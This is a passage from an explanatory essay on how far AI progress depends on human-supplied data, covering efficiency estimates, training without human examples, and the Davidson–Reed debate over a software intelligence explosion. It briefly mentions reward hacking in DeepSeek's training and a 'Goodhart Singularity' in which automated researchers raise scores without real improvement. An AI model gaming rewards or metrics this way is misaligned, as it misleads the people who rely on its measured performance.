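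They also divided the improvement between a simple 2012 model and GPT-3 into four parts. They attributed 49% of it to larger models, 32% to more text, 17% to more efficient use of data and 2% to more efficient use of parameters. By this estimate, nearly half of the improvement was related to data, and about two thirds of that came from using more text. The split between the two kinds of efficiency is not robust. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the efficiency gain to parameters.

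### Two explanations for the speed

Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI found estimates of software progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a tenfold yearly gain would make training almost a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that design changes can account for so much, because the two models' algorithms don't look very different.

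Better data is one explanation for past progress. Developers used to train on largely unprocessed web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it written by AI and aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Supporters of this view compare Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better despite a nearly identical design. They also expect that a model the size of GPT-4 would do much worse if trained on text like GPT-3's, but no developer has released such a model. Ho thinks data explains most of the gain, but he isn't certain, because some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output.

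The other explanation is that a few old inventions became more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. In their small experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the models became more accurate. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimated that an early form of the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. A second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the study could account for.

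Chinchilla scaling counts as an algorithmic improvement, but it also used more human text. Developers had been making models larger without increasing the training text in proportion. Under the new rule they increased both equally, which they could do only because enough text was available.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They estimated from other research that better data contributed at most a threefold gain, but left it out of their total because the estimate was too uncertain. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. If better data explained the whole difference, it would account for about 19% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

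Their result depends on extrapolating to training runs about 100,000 times as large as their biggest LSTM experiments, but other evidence also suggests that scale matters. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, later research found that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, also help more in larger training runs. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculated that if computing had stayed fixed at a low level, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

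*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case of algorithms depending on computing, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of training computing. If *A* is 10 and *T* is 4, capability is 16, and better algorithms add nothing until developers have more computing. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because companies were building larger computers. With fixed computing, they might have looked for different methods.

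### Seven recipes and seven datasets

An experiment from September 2026, which the current version of Gundlach's paper cites, tested models and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public model recipe, including the model's design and training settings, and one public collection of text. They then trained small models with all 49 combinations of recipe and text.

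The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was from OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, drew on much more of the web and used a trained program to pick pages likely to improve a model.

The experimenters gave every model the same ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing prediction error would have been unfair, because some text is easier to predict than other text. They varied the computing budget from 10^17 to 10^19 calculations and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text at each budget.

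At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Because such savings multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

ln(12.0) / [ln(12.0) + ln(3.7)] ≈ 66%.

Data therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain on this measure, and the model recipe for one third.

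The experimenters also report that efficiency improved 1.57 times a year, based on comparing the 2019 recipe trained on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe trained on 2025 data. The yearly gain was 1.51 times from data alone and 1.24 times from recipes alone, which would multiply to 1.87. Over six years, a rate of 1.57 gives a combined gain of about 15 times, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from recipes gives 44. The experimenters call the two gains mostly independent because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. In terms of computing saved, however, the gains overlap considerably.

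Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from changes to models overlap in a similar way. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold one.

The largest training runs in the crossed experiment used only about a ten-millionth of the computing in today's largest runs. Some inventions save little computing at that size, and others matter mainly because they stop large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't show. The researchers ran each of the 49 combinations only once, although they did at least three repeats of the runs used to calculate savings.

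The choice of tests also affected the result. The Pile, a later dataset with 22 kinds of sources, including medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests consisted of questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better on programming tests. The experiment covered only pretraining, not expert demonstrations, preference labels or reinforcement learning environments.

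The 66% estimate is compatible with Gundlach's much lower share for data because the two studies covered different changes and used different measures. The crossed experiment started in 2019, when the Transformer was already in use, and tested how well small models answered questions. Gundlach and colleagues started from the LSTM, measured prediction error and extrapolated to large training runs.

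*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, makes a rougher comparison that also starts in 2019. It looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to running the programs more efficiently and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, better data accounts for about 45% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. These factors are guesses by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, but nanochat is public, so anyone could test them.

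### Better data without new human work

The 12-fold gain from data in the crossed experiment didn't require anyone to write new text for AI. Most of the datasets were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment included no tests of new expert data or text written by AI.

Selecting training data has also come to need less human judgement. OpenWebText relied on Reddit users' votes, whereas newer datasets use trained programs. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), a language model gave the quality scores used to filter web text. Models trained on 172 billion tokens of the filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

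AI can also write or rewrite training text. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computing. This would appear in a residual as a gain of more than thirtyfold, because researchers usually leave out the computing used to produce the teacher. The small model needed no new human writing, though its teacher had learned from human text. Distillation can explain how the best models improve only if they learn from something more capable, such as an unreleased model.

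Automatic selection of training text may help less as training runs grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did worse with the full sample than with most of the filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the full sample than with any of the five when they were trained for long enough. One of the filters removed about 98% of the text, and much of what it removed was evidently still useful.

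Adding documents with their words in random order also helped some of the larger models. A scrambled sentence about Paris still puts "Paris" near "France", so a model can learn that the words are related.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for one version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, training on all the text could beat training on text selected by a standard filter once a run reaches about 10^30 calculations. This is around 10,000 times the size of the largest current runs, so filtering may remain useful for years. But if the estimate is right, small experiments exaggerate the long-run value of filtering. The total amount of human text matters more for a very large model, and better filters can't increase it.

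### Training without human examples

Retraining a system without human data shows more directly what it needs. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games. AlphaZero then learned Go, chess and shogi the same way, which *SPADE* (2026) describes as learning "with no human data". People still wrote the rules, which let a computer determine the winner of every game. The Diplomacy experiments showed that this approach is less reliable when success depends on human habits.

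*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained without human examples of how to reason. The company started with its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

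This is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well about such problems without copying people's worked solutions. But training still used two kinds of human-supplied data. One was the large body of text that the base model had learned from, which is why it could already solve 15.6% of the problems and had some successes to build on.

Training DeepSeek's model also required questions with answers that a program could check. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, and the model went through the full set 1.6 times, so there were about 208,000 questions. The model made more than five million attempts at them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the source of this reasoning data is unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much of it people wrote.

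R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a clear, conversational style. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company as seeing "better performance" than R1-Zero's with these examples. Later training added about 600,000 samples of reasoning and 200,000 of other work, such as writing and role-playing. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero therefore doesn't isolate the value of the human-designed examples.

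Training R1 also involved little direct human judgement of which answers were more helpful. DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers in each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough preference. The company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

A later system removed the human questions as well. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write short programming puzzles and then solve them. For example, it might invent a program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gave the correct answer. If the model solved a puzzle in a fraction *s* of its attempts, it received this reward for setting the puzzle:

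reward = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The model earned a reward of 0.875 for writing a puzzle that it solved in one of eight attempts, which encouraged it to write puzzles that were difficult but possible to solve. After training, it scored an average of 1.8 points higher in mathematics and programming than the best earlier systems trained on human-curated questions but without human reasoning examples.

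Zhao and colleagues also started from pretrained models, and what those models had learned in earlier training affected how much they gained from self-training. Of two 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the one specialised in programming began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same kind of training. Larger starting models also gained more.

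Researchers are trying to extend this approach to tasks that lack simple answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the roles of problem setter and solver. Its title includes the phrase "from zero data", but for language models such labels usually refer only to training after pretraining. No system in this line of work has learned human language without human text.

### Why the credit has no unique division

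Suppose a model's performance is the amount of text multiplied by the amount of computing. With 10 units of each, performance is 100. Removing all of either input reduces it to zero. By this test, each input is responsible for 100% of performance, and the shares add up to 200%.

Measuring the gain from increasing each input, instead of the loss from removing it, still doesn't settle how to divide the credit, because the gain depends on which input increases first. Suppose performance is text multiplied by computing, and both start at 1. Raising text to 10 first adds 9 points, and then raising computing to 10 adds 90. In the opposite order, computing adds 9 and text adds 90. A *Shapley value* averages an input's contribution over every possible order, which here gives each input 49.5 points. Ho and colleagues used this method for their four-way division. It divides credit consistently, but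 the equal shares don't mean that half the performance would remain without text.

The crossed experiment has the same difficulty. The following figures assume that both separate gains start from the 2019 model and dataset, and that the combined gain is 15. If data improves first, it contributes a factor of 12.0, or 92% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe improves first, it contributes a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of about four for data, or 52%. The average of the two data shares is 72%, close to the 66% from the separate gains.

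The choice of a starting model can change the result even more. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with size, but it doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. A share of "algorithmic progress" therefore means little unless the report also gives the starting model and the size of the training run.

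No comparable estimate exists for new expert data and human judgements, even for a single starting point. According to Epoch AI, existing studies don't fully capture progress in post-training, partly because companies publish too little about the computing it uses. To produce such an estimate, developers would need to train otherwise identical large models with and without the expert data, then test both on work outside the training tasks.

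Spending is weaker evidence of how much progress depended on human-supplied data. If a company spends $2 billion a year on outside data and $20 billion on computing, and has divided the money well, an extra dollar spent on either should help equally. Adding 1% more data would then improve its models about a tenth as much as adding 1% more computing.

Companies' spending on data reflects the value of a little more data, rather than what would happen without any. Companies also misjudge what will help, and some of their spending on computing goes toward producing data. Prices reflect scarcity as well as usefulness. A specialist's spreadsheet may cost thousands of dollars, while developers could copy much of the web for little more than the cost of collecting and storing it. The text that all of these models depend on therefore accounts for very little of the spending.

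## What the cases share, and how far they would slow automated AI research

The nine cases differ most in whether a larger budget shortens the wait.

| Case | What must come from the world or from people | Typical delay | Does money shorten it? | Best substitute | The need as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot learning | Recordings of movement, trials on real robots | Weeks or months to collect data, hours or days to test | Mostly | Video of people at work, simulation | Shrinks per task, but grows with finer work |
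| Self-driving cars | Miles on public roads | Months to years | Partly, because more cars mean more public risk | Injury counts, simulated crashes | Grows as failures become rarer |
| Preference data | Choices between answers | Minutes per choice, days or weeks per round | Yes | AI judges | Shrinks to checking the judges |
| Expert demonstrations and environments | Worked examples, tasks and marking schemes | About a week per task | Yes, unless experts are scarce | Tasks that AI writes and a program checks | Shrinks per task, but tasks get harder |
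| Negotiation, cooperation and persuasion | Other people's reactions | Minutes per conversation, months for lasting effects | Only for the conversations | Varied self-play, simulated users | Shrinks for training, remains for testing |
| Timing software developers | Work without AI, timed human baselines | Hours to months | Not for a single long task | Estimated times, records of past work | Grows as tasks lengthen |
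| Laboratory trial with novices | Beginners at the bench | Eight weeks, plus analysis | Only the analysis | Written tests, early steps of the work | Returns with each generation of models |
| Products in use | Users' behaviour over time | Hours for clicks, months for slow harms | Only for rare faults that show at once | Replayed conversations | Grows as agents work for longer |
| Judges in alignment research | Judgements of arguments and of what people want | Minutes to hours, or years for lasting effects | Partly | AI judges, automatic tests | Shrinks for known faults, grows for work people can't check |

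Spending more money shortens delays caused by a shortage of people or machines, but not delays built into the process, such as the eight weeks of a trial. These fixed delays come almost entirely from testing, since developers can usually get training data faster by paying more people to produce it. They slow safety decisions more than gains in capability, because a company can often measure a gain in capability without waiting.

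How well a substitute works depends on how easily someone can check the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and treated every method of AI self-improvement as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. It ranked these signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and the most convincing improvements came with the strongest signals. Tests on code rank near the top, but there is no comparable way to check a substitute for a year's experience of a product.

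### If a tenth of the work stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 are computer work and 10 are spent waiting for a trial. If AI does the computer work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 weeks and the whole project takes 10.9. The project is about nine times faster, and the trial now fills 92% of the time. The general formula is *Amdahl's law*:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

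where *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If the trial had taken 30 of the 100 weeks, the project would be only about three times faster. Even instant computer work can't raise the speedup above 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 in the first example and 3.3 in the second.

The 10% and 30% are assumptions. The share that matters is the time that holds up the project, which may have little to do with how many hours people work. An eight-week trial with a few dozen volunteers adds eight weeks if the next decision depends on its results, while a thousand annotators add no delay if they finish their labels while a training run is still going.

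Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same things in the same proportions. Because computer work would take so little time, they would probably use more of it to plan trials that each answer more questions. If this halved the waiting to five weeks, the project would take 5.9 weeks, 17 times faster than the original.

### When software work can replace the slow input

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

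*Y* = [*a* × *D*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *S*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *Y* is research output, *D* is the slow input, *S* is software work, and *a* is the weight of the slow input. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the following examples, *D* stays at 1, *a* is 0.1, and *S* starts at 1 and grows. These values, and the two used for *σ*, are assumptions.

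| Software work multiplied by | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 | About 8,100 |

A fixed supply of the slow input caps output if *σ* is below 1, but not if *σ* is 1 or higher. With *σ* = 0.5, for example, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and output can never exceed 10. With *σ* = 2, output has no cap because enough extra software work makes up for the missing data.

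At *σ* = 1, output is *S*^(1 − *a*). Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this kind of calculation for computing power in a footnote. He guesses that when AI systems alone could do as much research as people alone, the two together would supply about ten times as much thinking. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2).

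The only estimates of *σ* here concern computing power and research staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted the total computing power available for research, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. With 27 observations and rough figures for several inputs, the data can't show which way of counting is right.

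Slow inputs raise the same difficulty. *σ* looks fairly high if *D* is the number of hours of robot recordings, because video of people can replace many of them, but much lower if *D* is the number of completed eight-week trials. *σ* may also fall as more of the input is replaced. AI judges took over most preference labelling without much trouble, but the last few hundred human comparisons, which reveal the judges' biases, are much harder to replace.

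### Delays inside a feedback loop

A delay matters more when each improvement helps to produce the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research as a loop in which a better model raises research productivity only after a delay *τ*. That delay includes evaluating the improvement, training a new model with it and putting the model to work. Suppose each gain returns one cycle later as a gain *g* times as large. However much research a company does per month, the gains can't grow faster than at the rate

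ln(*g*) / *τ*.

With *g* = 2 and a cycle of half a year, gains can double at most once every six months. Extra researchers can bring the company closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it. The half-year cycle is Burtsev's assumption, and the value of *g* is made up for this example.

If a company had to finish an eight-week trial before its researchers could use each new model, *τ* could never drop below eight weeks. But a company can let its researchers use a model during the trial, so that the trial delays only the public release. Fixed delays therefore slow the loop only if the company or a law requires the evidence before internal use.

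### Davidson's case for a modest slowdown

Tom Davidson argues in a September 2026 essay for Forethought that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion without preventing it. He distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A shortage of *quantity* means a developer needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles. A shortage of *quality* means it needs examples of the same skills at a higher level, such as expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. A shortage of *coverage* means the skill is missing from the data. The data may include thousands of finished financial spreadsheets, for example, but no record of the steps a banker takes to build one.

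He also divides future progress into three phases. AI systems first become as good as people at AI research, then improve AI software very quickly inside data centres, and finally learn the thousands of other jobs in the economy.

Davidson concedes most about the first of these phases, which he says has not been his focus. He accepts that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but there is much less data showing research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If practice on one research task does little to improve AI's performance on others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. He is more confident about what happens once AI has learned that job.

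He isn't worried about having enough data for the explosion itself, because better software reduces how much a model needs and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Developers could also get more from each practice task by rewarding intermediate steps as well as the final result, although he regards that as a one-time gain.

Quality is a more serious problem because of what he calls the human-quality ceiling. Until now, developers have improved their data mostly by drawing on skill that people already had, as when OpenAI paid former bankers for spreadsheets. That approach can't take the data beyond the level of the best experts, so AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking for much longer than usual or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

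Forethought gives an example of how progress could still accelerate despite the data problem. Suppose that without this problem, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any person's. If the problem makes everything take 50% longer, the two steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

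The example works because the handicap is the same at both steps. If the second step instead took six times as long as it would have without the data problem, both would last six months and there would be no acceleration. Davidson argues that the handicap is equal because neither step can draw on a reserve of human data. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that constructing better data is equally hard at every level. He also points out that data in many fields has been getting close to expert quality for some time. If software progress hasn't slowed in those fields, which he thinks plausible, the effect is probably small.

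### The cost of techniques nobody has written about

In Davidson's account, the coverage problem comes from AI's own inventions. Current models learned about the Transformer design from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote about it. A technique an AI system invented last week has no such literature. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person processes in a lifetime, so they may be as good as human researchers with familiar methods but worse with new ones they invent themselves. He calls this disadvantage the *paradigm tax*.

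The AI could write up its invention and add the paper to the next model's training data, but Davidson thinks a handful of papers would do little for a learner that needs so many examples. The AI would have to generate a large and varied body of text and code showing the technique in use, and models often learn less from such synthetic data than from human writing. A company could do this, but it would take time and computing power. If it didn't, it would avoid some promising techniques, which would also slow progress.

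New methods slow people down similarly, because nobody has ten years' experience with them. Eventually AI may adapt faster than people, since thousands of copies could practise with a new method at once. Davidson therefore expects the slowdown for AI to disappear once AI systems can learn from about as few examples as people.

Davidson would be surprised if the problems of quality and coverage together made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. The estimate also leaves out shortages of computing power, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Davidson accepts that the explosion might not happen at all if many software improvements help only in larger training runs.

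For the final phase, Davidson imagines a thousand people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras, which would produce more than 300 years of experience in four months. He expects AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion. Many firms would be reluctant to hand over data that gives them an advantage, but an AI company could pay them more than their expected profits, or train a model that only the firm supplying the data may use. He admits that such deals could fail because of distrust, employees' resistance or legal barriers.

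The thousand recordings solve a throughput problem by capturing a great deal of work, but no case in them lasts longer than four months. So they couldn't show how a lawyer's early decision affected a trial two years later, unless somebody reconstructed the earlier part from old files.

### Reed's case that the practice data doesn't exist

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published his opposing argument in May 2026, four months before Davidson's essay. Reed allows that AI might take over AI research, but he denies that this would quickly make AI superhuman at everything else.

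He starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they have practised. Models could pass the American bar exam long before they could practise law, and he expects their abilities to remain uneven after AI research is automated. For most work, he argues, nobody has recorded the data needed for practice in a form that a model could use, so even a learner that needs a thousand times less data would have nothing to learn from.

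Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data, and thinks most other work is in the same position today. One of his examples is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. A model that has read the advice can write well about the game and still choose poor moves, much as a chess program would if it had trained on commentary instead of games.

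He thinks simulation can't fill the gap because automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job is accurate, so they may improve their scores without improving at the job. He calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed's other reason, which is more speculative, is that some information comes into existence only when people act in a market. Before a product goes on sale, there may be no record of how much customers will pay for it or how competitors will respond, and the customers may not know either. A simulator can't copy a record that doesn't exist yet, however intelligent it is. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to acquire most skills by working in the economy.

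This argument is strongest for work that depends on many people reacting to one another, such as setting prices or running a campaign. It is weaker for repairing an engine, because the same physical laws apply before and after the product reaches the market. Even in a market, past behaviour gives some guidance. Human companies also enter markets with little information and learn from the first few months of sales, so an AI system might do the same without needing years of data.

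### Whether a learning method carries over

The sharpest disagreement is over what AI could learn inside a data centre and then use outside it. Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it now works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved among hunters, yet people use it to learn mathematics. Davidson expects that if AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, it would also work for physical and social tasks, given a modest amount of data from each.

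To test this, he proposes that researchers develop the method on mathematics and programming, then see how well it learns very different digital tasks, such as a large online game, specialist accounting software or a government's old computer systems. They could add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the method until it worked on those too. Hunters' brains evolved without any test of whether they would be good at accounting, so he thinks AI companies are in a much better position than evolution was to find methods that transfer.

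Reed had already objected to this plan. To decide which of two learning methods copes better with the real world, researchers need to try them on varied real problems, which an isolated data centre doesn't have. Davidson's plan partly meets the objection by including some real tasks, but neither Reed nor Davidson says how many would be enough. The number matters a great deal because each physical or social test may take days or months, while digital ones run at software speed.

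Davidson's examples are good evidence that a learning method can work in several fields, but weaker evidence about how much data it will need in each. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner. The Transformer also works for robots, but robot developers still collect tens of thousands of hours of recordings. In his human example, evolution shaped brains in a physical and social world, and they then turned out to be good at abstract problems, whereas his plan needs success at abstract and digital problems to carry over to the physical and social world.

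Davidson has a stronger answer for AI research itself. The company's own laboratory is the real workplace, so its AI systems can see where they fail, and human experts can help until late in the process. Reed accepts that programming is an exception to his argument because AI companies use their own coding tools. But he told Transformer that AI research also includes running huge computer clusters, coordinating many projects and even making the chips, and that much of the knowledge needed for this work exists only in people's heads. Chip-making matters less to Davidson's scenario, which assumes only software improves.

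Transformer also reports Reed's reply to the idea of recording people at work. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained each step, he suspects developers would first need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take even longer. These delays could add several years to the process. Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be very good at inventing entirely new approaches, which Davidson's efficient learning method may require.

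### Data in an economic model of self-improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, offers a way to combine the two positions. It separates *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so progress in that research could accelerate while a lack of data held back broad capabilities. Davidson could then be right about AI research and Reed about most other work.

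The model also allows an outcome less convenient for Davidson, in which AI systems become excellent at improving measurable scores but remain poor at the kind of breakthrough that would let them learn efficiently in new settings. But an AI system that was only trying to raise its scores might happen to make such a breakthrough.

In the model, more capable AI also earns more, and the income pays for more data, which makes the next AI more capable. This loop could continue after the easily available data ran out, but only as fast as companies could sell AI and collect data. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so they could not calculate how strong the loop is.

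They did estimate the main loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. It sustains its own acceleration if

*x* × *y* × *z* > 1,

where *x* is how strongly algorithms improve in response to more research effort, *y* is how much one extra point of AI capability raises research effort, and *z* is how much better algorithms raise capability. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. From earlier studies they take *x* as about 1 and *z* as about 6.5. The loop is then strong enough if *y* is above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

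To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points from early 2025, when they assume AI gave little or no help, to Claude Opus 4.8. Since 1.09^16 is about 4, each point raised productivity by roughly 9%. That is below 15%, even though staff probably overstated their productivity. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

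The comparison is sensitive to *x*, and so to the disputed role of data in past progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, as Anson Ho guesses for the whole of training, *x* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If efficiency triples but half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from human-supplied data that automated researchers couldn't replace, *x* is 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 31%. Current evidence rules out neither case, so an estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% is only weak evidence that an explosion hasn't begun.

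### The facts in dispute

Much of the uncertainty about the first phase comes from not knowing how far practice on one research task improves a model's performance on others. Neither Reed nor Davidson sees much evidence of such transfer so far.

They differ more on whether AI can find a much more efficient way to learn. Reed argues that past progress came largely from better data and that the record of improving sample efficiency is weak. Davidson is also unsure how much the efficiency of training has improved. His case relies on the fact that people learn from far less data, and on several possible ways to match them, such as models that learn on the job. The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long AI researchers would take to achieve it.

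The two also make different assumptions about how many rounds of real-world data a new skill requires. Davidson's thousand workers finish in four months because he counts one round, but Reed expects the first round to go wrong. Six four-month rounds, each depending on the last, would take two years however many people took part.

Neither of them expects data to block progress permanently. According to Transformer, the optimists expect AI to begin transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics expect that to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more.
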